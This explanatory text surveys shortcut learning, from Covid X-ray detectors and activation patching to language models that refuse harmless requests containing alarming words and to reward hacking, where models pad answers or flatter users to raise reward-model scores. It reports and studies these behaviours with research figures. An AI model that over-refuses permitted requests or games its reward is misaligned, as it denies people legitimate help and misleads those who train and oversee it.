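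Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted places where radiologists do not routinely look for Covid: the markers for left and right, arrows drawn on images for publication, the edges of the picture, or the diaphragm.

A highlighted shortcut is evidence that a model relies on it, but not proof, because a feature can raise the model's score without ever changing its answer, as in Vandenburgh's example.

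Attribution maps highlight locations, and one location can contain several features. A highlight over the heart could come from the heart's outline or from the wires of a pacemaker. Some maps may not reflect what the model has learned. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which attribution maps stayed largely the same after researchers randomised the model's parameters.

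The absence of a highlight is also weak evidence. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel may have no effect on a classifier even if replacing the whole background would change its answer. They therefore work with features that people can name, such as fluid in the lung. Two such features may both correlate with the output because the disease causes both, even if the classifier uses only one. Sani and colleagues use tests of conditional independence to distinguish features that influence the output from those that only correlate with it. The tests rely on the assumption that independence in the data reflects the absence of a causal link, so they could miss a classifier that combines two shortcuts by exclusive-or.

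### Editing X-rays

DeGrave and colleagues followed up their maps by editing the images. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of Covid patients from the online collection with about 112,000 X-rays from the American hospital. Their second, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 X-rays of Covid patients and about 96,000 others. Detectors trained on either dataset did much worse on the other, even though the Covid and non-Covid images in the Spanish dataset came from more similar sources.

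The drop alone does not prove that the detectors used shortcuts, because the Spanish images may have been harder to classify. Images in publications may show unusually clear signs of Covid, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid. The drop remained, and using simpler models did not reduce it.

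They then trained a pair of image generators to make X-rays of patients without Covid look like those of Covid patients, and the reverse. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders of the picture. The detectors reliably assigned the altered images to the class they were made to resemble. The generators had therefore changed most of what the detectors used, but this test could not separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers because both changed together.

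Smaller edits could separate them. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray of a Covid patient and one of a patient without Covid. In another X-ray of a patient without Covid, they moved the shoulders to the top corners. As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. Each row of the table describes one image.

| Edit | Change in log odds of Covid | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
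|---|---|---|---|
| Covid image receives the other marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| non-Covid image receives the Covid image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

These effects are large, and the control makes it unlikely that just any change to the image would have produced them. But single images cannot show how often a marker changes the detector's answer. If the original odds were below 1 in 700, multiplying them by 700 would not change the answer.

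Editing can also reveal shortcuts that testing at another hospital would miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as those that supplied the training data. If more men than women had Covid at both hospitals, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and keep its accuracy.

### Adding and removing shortcuts by diffusion

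Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than moving a marker, because the anatomy behind the pacemaker has to be filled in. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios et al., 2024) does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The method adds noise to a real X-ray, and the model then removes it while a second network that recognises pacemakers steers each step towards an image without one. A penalty keeps the new image close to the original, and a mask restores regions that the process has barely changed. The same procedure can add a pacemaker. On 1,000 photographs of faces, the procedure took 46 minutes, compared with more than 12 hours for the method it builds on.

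Weng and colleagues tested whether such edits can detect reliance on a shortcut. They trained classifiers on data in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50 per cent, the shortcut and the label were unrelated. They then added or removed the shortcut in a balanced set of test images. The table gives the average size of the resulting change in predicted probability.

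| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In every task, the more closely the shortcut had matched the label in training, the more the edits changed the prediction. The test does not require a diagnosis for each new image, so a hospital could run it on unlabelled X-rays.

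The last column shows why a single number is hard to interpret. The heart classifier trained on balanced data was unlikely to rely on pacemakers, yet its predictions changed by 0.12 on average. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so they may come from imperfect editing. A hospital with only one detector has no such classifier for comparison and might mistake a change of 0.12 for reliance on a shortcut.

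The measured effect also depends on whether the edit adds or removes the shortcut. For the lung classifier trained on the fully correlated data, adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A tester who only removed drains could have concluded that the classifier hardly used them.

### When an edit changes more than the shortcut

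The main weakness of these tests is that an edit may change more than the intended feature. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur in the same patients, so a generator that removes the pacemaker might also shrink the heart. A classifier that looks only at the heart would then change its output and appear to rely on the pacemaker. An edit may also remove too little of the feature. If the generator removes the pacemaker's battery but leaves its wires, a classifier that responds to the wires will pass the test.

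Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes changes more than the target. The network that steers the edits can itself learn a shortcut, for example by recognising pacemakers from the size of the heart. They trained it only on patients with the disease in question so that it could not use the presence of disease as a cue. The mask also limits unintended changes, but it works better for small objects than for features that affect the whole image, such as exposure.

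Covering part of an image avoids the need for a generator, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, note that masking can destroy an image's meaning and produce pictures unlike any in the training data. The output may then change because the picture is unusual, rather than because the model relied on the covered feature. Even if the change does come from losing that feature, this doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut. A classifier that fails to recognise a swan once its head is covered may rely too heavily on the head, but the head is still one of the features it should use.

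Control edits help with strangeness. Tarantino and colleagues use them to test models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. They alter parts of the input that prior knowledge marks as relevant to binding, then alter the same number of other parts in the same way. If the typical changes in the model's score are m₁ for the relevant parts and m₂ for the others, the model receives a rating of

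|m₁| / (|m₁| + |m₂|).

Changes of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a rating of 0.75. Models with similar accuracy received substantially different ratings. But this kind of control cannot detect a side effect that occurs only with the edit of interest, such as the heart shrinking when the edit removes the pacemaker.

### Activation patching

Edits to the input show whether the output depends on a feature, while edits inside the network can show which internal quantities carry that dependence. The standard method is activation patching, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate with a language model that has to choose between "is" and "are":

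1. Run the model on "The teacher" and record how strongly it prefers "are" to "is", measured as m = log P(are) − log P(is).
2. Run it on "The teachers" and record the internal value a that is under test, such as the activation of one neuron.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, but replace a with its value from the second run and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the first preference from the third.

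The change in m is the indirect effect of a. If m was −3 in the first run and −1 after the replacement, the indirect effect is 2, so this neuron carries some of the information that the subject is plural.

Patching can distinguish a shortcut that affects a model's internal values from one that also affects its output. Vandenburgh's model computes z = x + 0.3xy and applies a cutoff to z. In a run where z would be 1, patching it to 1.3 leaves the output at 1 under the original cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.1, the same patch changes the output from 0 to 1.

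Running a large network once for every neuron would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects of many internal values at once from the slope of m with respect to each. They also replace neurons with more interpretable units, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for this purpose, approximates the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to feminine pronouns, for example. The approximation leaves out between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance.

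### Removing features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier's output, looked at the texts in which each was active, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The table gives results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On these biographies, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender half the time.

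| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| after removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| after removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features made the classifier's output almost unrelated to gender, which confirms that the original classifier relied on gender. Unlike invariance penalties and last-layer retraining, this repair needed no examples of male nurses or female professors, because people inspected the features and chose which ones to remove.

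Later work suggests that the task was easy. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, removing only the 10 features at the stage where the model first turns words into numbers gives 85.6 per cent accuracy, and 72.3 per cent on the worst combination. Much of the repair may therefore consist of deleting gendered words, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate the method, not that the method is bad.

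*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 88.5 per cent accuracy on the worst combination with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary ones. But its method used gender labels from the balanced data to choose which features to remove, so the gain may not come entirely from better autoencoders.

Removing a bias from a larger model might also remove knowledge that the model needs. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed selected features from Gemma-2-9B, a language model more than a hundred times larger than the one Marks and colleagues used. This reduced stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic groups associated with names. Finding complete circuits in models of this size is harder, and *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes significant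 problems in scaling up the original method.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Patching tells us what happens when someone changes an internal value, but people often want to know what would have happened in a particular case. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They distinguish three levels of claim, each of which requires stronger evidence than the one before:

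- Associational: an internal value goes together with the output.
- Interventional: changing the value changes the output, on average over a set of inputs.
- Counterfactual: for this input, changing the value would have changed the output.

A probe that can read gender from a network supports only a claim about correlation, while patching normally supports a claim about the effect of an intervention. Questions about safety are often counterfactual, such as whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. Whether a detector would have given the same answer if this patient had been healthy is also a counterfactual question, but it concerns knowledge rather than harm.

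Results can differ between levels, as with the detector that outputs "Covid" for either an opacity or high shoulders. Patching the internal signal for high shoulders into a run on a healthy patient produces the output "Covid", so the signal is sufficient. Removing it from a run on a patient with both features doesn't change the output, so the signal was not necessary for that diagnosis. An average can also hide opposite effects in individual cases, as with the exclusive-or detector.

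In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. About half the claims were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. The researchers attribute this to unsettled terminology, since a verb like "encodes" may or may not imply a cause.

Their argument applies less to some counterfactuals than to others. If a network has no randomness, a tester can rerun it on the same X-ray with one activation changed to find out what it would have answered. But finding out what the X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been healthy requires a causal model of how the image was produced, because the image depends on the patient's body and the scanner.

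### Which counterfactual questions a model can answer

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) work out which types of model can answer such questions from observational data in *From Black-box to Causal-box*. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if all models of that type that fit the same data must give the same answer. Models that predict directly from pixels never meet this condition, and models that predict from named features they first extract, such as "smiling", do not always meet it.

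Their example is a classifier that calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60 per cent of smiling people and 30 per cent of the others have high cheekbones. The classifier would still have called a smiling person with high cheekbones attractive without the smile only if the cheekbones would still have been high. Two different assumptions about the probability of this fit the data exactly. It is 30 per cent if having high cheekbones when serious is unrelated to having them when smiling, and 50 per cent if everyone who has high cheekbones when serious also has them when smiling.

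Hwang and colleagues prove that a counterfactual question about a model can be answered if and only if every feature the model uses is either one that the question changes or one that those changes don't affect. A classifier that uses smiling and gender meets this criterion for a question about smiling, because smiling does not affect gender. If the classifier also uses cheekbones, it fails the criterion, because smiling affects them. Making more questions answerable may therefore require a model to use fewer features. In an experiment with coloured digits, the most accurate model used every feature, but estimates of how it would respond to a different digit were badly wrong.

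For a shortcut, the criterion is often easy to meet. Shoulder height does not cause opacities, so if a detector first extracts both features, a tester can determine what it would have diagnosed had the shoulders been lower. It is harder to determine what it would have diagnosed had the patient been healthy, because the disease causes opacities. Additional knowledge can still make this possible, such as knowing that healthy patients never have opacities.

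Edited X-rays can still be useful despite the result for pixel-based models, because that result concerns what observational data alone can determine. Moving the shoulders in an image adds an assumption about what else would have stayed the same, and the test is only as good as that assumption. For example, a correct edit to a smile would also have to change the cheekbones, so it would be a mistake to leave the rest of the face untouched.

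### What a passed test covers

Suppose a hospital edits the shoulder position in 300 randomly chosen X-rays and the detector's answer never changes. If the edit changed the answer for 1 per cent of such images, the probability of seeing no change in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the edit changes the answer for less than 1 per cent of similar patients.

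The choice of patients matters as much as their number. If all 300 had visible opacities, the detector that accepts either sign would pass, because the opacities alone produce the answer "Covid". Among patients without opacities, the same edit would change every answer. If all the images were bright, the test would also miss a detector that responds to shoulder height only in dark images.

As with word swaps in text, a model that passes a test for one shortcut may still rely on others. The hospital can conclude that it found no reliance on shoulder height in the kinds of X-ray it tried, assuming that its edits changed the shoulders and nothing else that mattered.

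## Shortcut features in language-model refusal and reward models

Language models can also rely on shortcuts when they refuse requests. Developers train them not to help people cause harm and call this safety training, so "safety" here is close to its engineering sense. The target feature is harmful intent. One shortcut is alarming words, which are common in harmful requests but also occur in harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Another is the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software puts around a user's message.

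### How a good score can hide a shortcut

Suppose a benchmark consists of harmful requests with alarming words and harmless requests without them. A model that refuses every request containing an alarming word gets a perfect score, because the benchmark covers only the first and last rows of this table.

| Request | Wording | Model's response | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | alarming | refuses | yes |
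| harmful | plain | helps | no |
| harmless | alarming | refuses | no |
| harmless | plain | helps | yes |

A benchmark with only harmful requests is even less informative, because a model that refuses everything passes it. Researchers have built separate benchmarks of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists several, including XSTest, which is hand-written, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts.

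The evidence about plainly worded harmful requests is less direct. *Which Words a Model Fears* cites findings that models fulfil harmful requests more often after certain changes in wording or style. We would expect this from a model that relies on wording, but a new style can also make a request's intent harder to recognise.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, tested refusals on 150 matched pairs of requests. For each harmful request, they had a language model write a harmless one that used the same sensitive words for a purpose such as education or defence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning refused 148 of the harmful requests and 142 of the harmless ones, though any answer to a harmless request that was not fully helpful counted as a refusal.

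If we treat a refusal as the verdict "this request is harmful", we can ask whether that verdict is safe in the epistemological sense. The model correctly refused 148 of the 150 harmful requests, and in at least 140 of those cases it must also have refused the harmless version. If the harmless version is a relevant alternative, at least 140 of the correct refusals were unsafe.

### How DeShortcut-Align works

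Liu and colleagues divide a prompt X into two parts, X = (C, S), where C is the intent and S contains the shortcuts, meaning sensitive words and the template. They argue that ordinary training favours S because refusals are alike. In their main reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. If every answer is a refusal with the maximum score, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing more, even if it refuses because of a single word. Solutions to maths problems vary, so no stock response can earn the maximum score on them.

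Their training records fit this explanation. Dependence on the template grew during the first 40 steps and then shrank. Refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100, when learning nearly stopped.

DeShortcut-Align first looks for the words that most affect a refusal. It masks one word xᵢ at a time and calculates

sensitivity(xᵢ) = |average over t of [log P(yₜ | prompt with xᵢ masked) − log P(yₜ | prompt)]|,

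where the yₜ are the successive words of a known refusal. It then averages the result over three versions of the prompt with different amounts of template. If masking a word lowers the average log probability from −0.1 to −0.7, for example, the sensitivity is 0.6. A high value does not prove that the word is a shortcut, since it may be what makes the request harmful. The calculation also holds the model's written reasoning fixed, so it can miss words that affect the refusal only through that reasoning.

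Next, one language model writes a harmless request containing the most sensitive words, and another writes a helpful answer. Liu and colleagues added 627 of these examples to 1,000 harmful requests for supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given answers.

The last step is a consistency penalty, which trains the model to give the same safe answer y to a harmful request when it cannot see the template:

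loss = −log P(y | X) − α log P(y | X′).

Here X′ is the prompt with the template hidden, and α is 0.5. In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty applies only to answers that a judge model rates highly. Developers know which parts of a prompt belong to the template, so they can construct the counterfactual input X′ directly, as Veitch and colleagues could with their artificial suffixes.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each refusal rate is an average over three benchmarks, and the last column shows the average over four tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

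| Training | Harmful refused, with template | Harmful refused, without template | Harmless refused | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before safety training | 46.4% | 45.2% | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| supervised | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| supervised, DeShortcut-Align | 86.1% | 82.5% | 33.7% | 62.8% |
| reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| reinforcement learning, DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 93.4% | 31.0% | 65.8% |

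Under reinforcement learning, the method reduced refusals of harmless requests in the 150 matched pairs from 142 to 49, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 148 to 147. About a third of the correct refusals therefore remained unsafe in the epistemological sense.

The improvement with the template is less clear. Under reinforcement learning, the gap between the first two columns shrank from 6.5 to 3.6 points, but only because the model refused fewer harmful requests when the template was present. In two other models, however, refusals without the template rose by about 3 and 7 points.

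Removing one shortcut also increased reliance on the other. When Liu and colleagues added the harmless requests without the consistency penalty, the template gap grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points. The image classifiers trained on UrbanCars likewise relied more on the second object once training discouraged use of the background.

DeShortcut-Align also raised the average refusal rate from 92.7 to 97.7 per cent against three kinds of attack that were not part of its training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model does not rely on secondary shortcuts, but three kinds of attack are too few to support that conclusion. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge elsewhere that models may exploit other patterns, such as word position or response style.

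### Why intent is harder to isolate than disease

Changing a word in a request can change what the person is asking for, whereas a tester can move the shoulders in an X-ray without changing the lungs. A model invariant to every alarming word would have to ignore much of the evidence about intent, so a consistency penalty makes sense for the template but not for words. For words, DeShortcut-Align adds harmless requests with alarming words, which were scarce in the training data. It does not add a matching set of harmful requests in plain language, so its results are weak evidence about those.

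Intent also can't be observed directly. A laboratory test can confirm Covid, but the labels for intent come from people or models that read the same text as the model under test. People can also send the same message for different purposes. If 20 per cent of the people who send a message mean harm, a model that sees only the message will misjudge at least 20 per cent of the senders, whatever features it uses.

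No one has a complete list of the shortcuts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models can learn to refuse in response to the harmless wording around the harmful part of a training example. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this wording than the harmless requests they accepted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that the standard refusal statement in training answers also contributes to false refusals.

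A low error rate on every combination of intent and wording would limit how much a model could rely on the wording. Liu and colleagues did not show this, because the model still refused about a third of the harmless requests and they did not test plainly worded harmful ones separately. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the method greatly reduces reliance on alarming words in the kinds of request they tested.

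### Making reward models invariant

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, can use shortcuts too. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If r is the score, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

In a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead corresponds to a 73 per cent probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The target feature is quality, but length or agreement with the user can also predict which answer people chose. If the reward model relies on these shortcuts, a language model trained on its scores can raise them by padding its answers or flattering the user, which researchers call reward hacking.

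Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply Veitch's marginal and conditional penalties to reward models, with "preferred" and "rejected" as the two labels. In one experiment, they put "Yes, you are right." before the correct answer in 80 per cent of pairs and before the incorrect one in the rest. They then used each reward model to train a language model. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 93 per cent of test questions. The share was 63 per cent with the marginal penalty and 20 per cent with the conditional one.

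Wang and colleagues derive the marginal penalty from a causal graph in which the text causes the label. The conditional penalty probably worked better here because they placed the phrase according to which answer was correct, which made the text partly an effect of the label. On film reviews, however, the conditional penalty reduced reliance on irrelevant topics but lowered average accuracy from about 74 to 59 per cent, while the marginal penalty raised it to 88 per cent. As with Veitch's classifiers, even a penalty of zero would not guarantee invariance.

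Both penalties require someone to name the shortcut. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's representation into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. An additional network learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever information helps the prediction.

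They tested the method by adding a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of preferred answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data. This lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points compared with training on the original data. Two earlier methods lost 8.9 and 4.0 points, and the new method lost 1.7. The new method was also more accurate than the ordinary model on unfamiliar maths problems (85.6 against 83.0 per cent) and dialogues (62.3 against 59.7 per cent).

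These results are encouraging, but the training objective does not guarantee that the "causal" part contains only causes of quality. A shortcut that predicts preferences improves the score, and the additional network pushes it out of the non-causal part. The preference data alone is not enough to distinguish such a shortcut from a real sign of quality.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) specify the causes of quality instead of the shortcuts. A language model identifies relevant attributes, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, because neither answer is then useful and they differ only superficially.

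With one base model, this method ranked the better answer first in 87.8 per cent of cases on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2 per cent for ordinary training and 82.5 per cent for an earlier method that also adds artificial examples. The largest gain over the earlier method was in the safety category, from 74.7 to 87.1 per cent, but with some base models this method did slightly worse on chat questions.

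Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the error in estimating the true causes of quality grows only slowly with the number of shortcuts. The proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that the causes of quality don't affect any shortcut. Real answers can violate the second assumption, since making an explanation clearer may also make it longer.

### Measuring what a reward model rewards

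Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measure the average effect of an attribute on the score. If Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of an answer with and without the attribute, the effect is

E[r(Y(1)) − r(Y(0))].

A language model that rewrites an answer to change the attribute may change other things too. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 2 points for correct spelling. A negative review with spelling mistakes scores 0. If the rewriter makes the tone positive and also corrects the spelling, the score rises to 3, so the effect of tone appears to be 3 points. Reber and colleagues rewrite the positive version again to make its tone negative. The spelling stays correct and the score is 2, so the difference between the two rewrites is 1 point, which is the true effect of tone.

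They prove that this works on average if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. The first condition would fail if the rewriter added detail when making answers more helpful but did not remove it when making them less helpful. Even a correct average of zero would not establish invariance, because positive and negative effects on individual answers could cancel out.

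*DynaCF* (2026) instead examines individual pairs of answers. It rewrites the preferred answer to change its style but not its content, then checks whether the reward model now prefers the other answer. If it finds no valid rewrite, it sets the pair's sensitivity to style to zero, so an untested pair counts as evidence that the model does not rely on style.

Tests that edit the prompt have a further problem, because the difference between scores for two prompts may be meaningless. Demir and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the preference formula unchanged. This is why their most successful remedy compares answers to the same prompt.

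People like some of the features that appear to be shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's on edited answers. Their preferences differed by more than 50 per cent for vague or jargon-filled answers, but by only about 15 per cent for structured answers, such as lists. Whether structure is a shortcut depends on whether the reward model is meant to predict people's preferences or judge correctness.

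### When a fix moves the bias

Different studies test different features. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses tests for seven superficial biases, including length, assertiveness and an appearance of authority. Correcting one bias can increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not have these effects.

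Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of benchmark answers can distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias or makes answers worse, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Training changes which answers the language model writes, and the new answers may be rare in the benchmark. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to certify that a fix had succeeded.

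Their remedy is to measure several features, as well as quality, in the answers that the language model writes after training. Wang and colleagues did test the trained model in their experiment with the agreeing phrase, but they counted only that phrase, so they could have missed flattery phrased differently. Under Lamparth and colleagues' assumptions, the broader test can distinguish a successful fix from a substitution, but only among the measured features.
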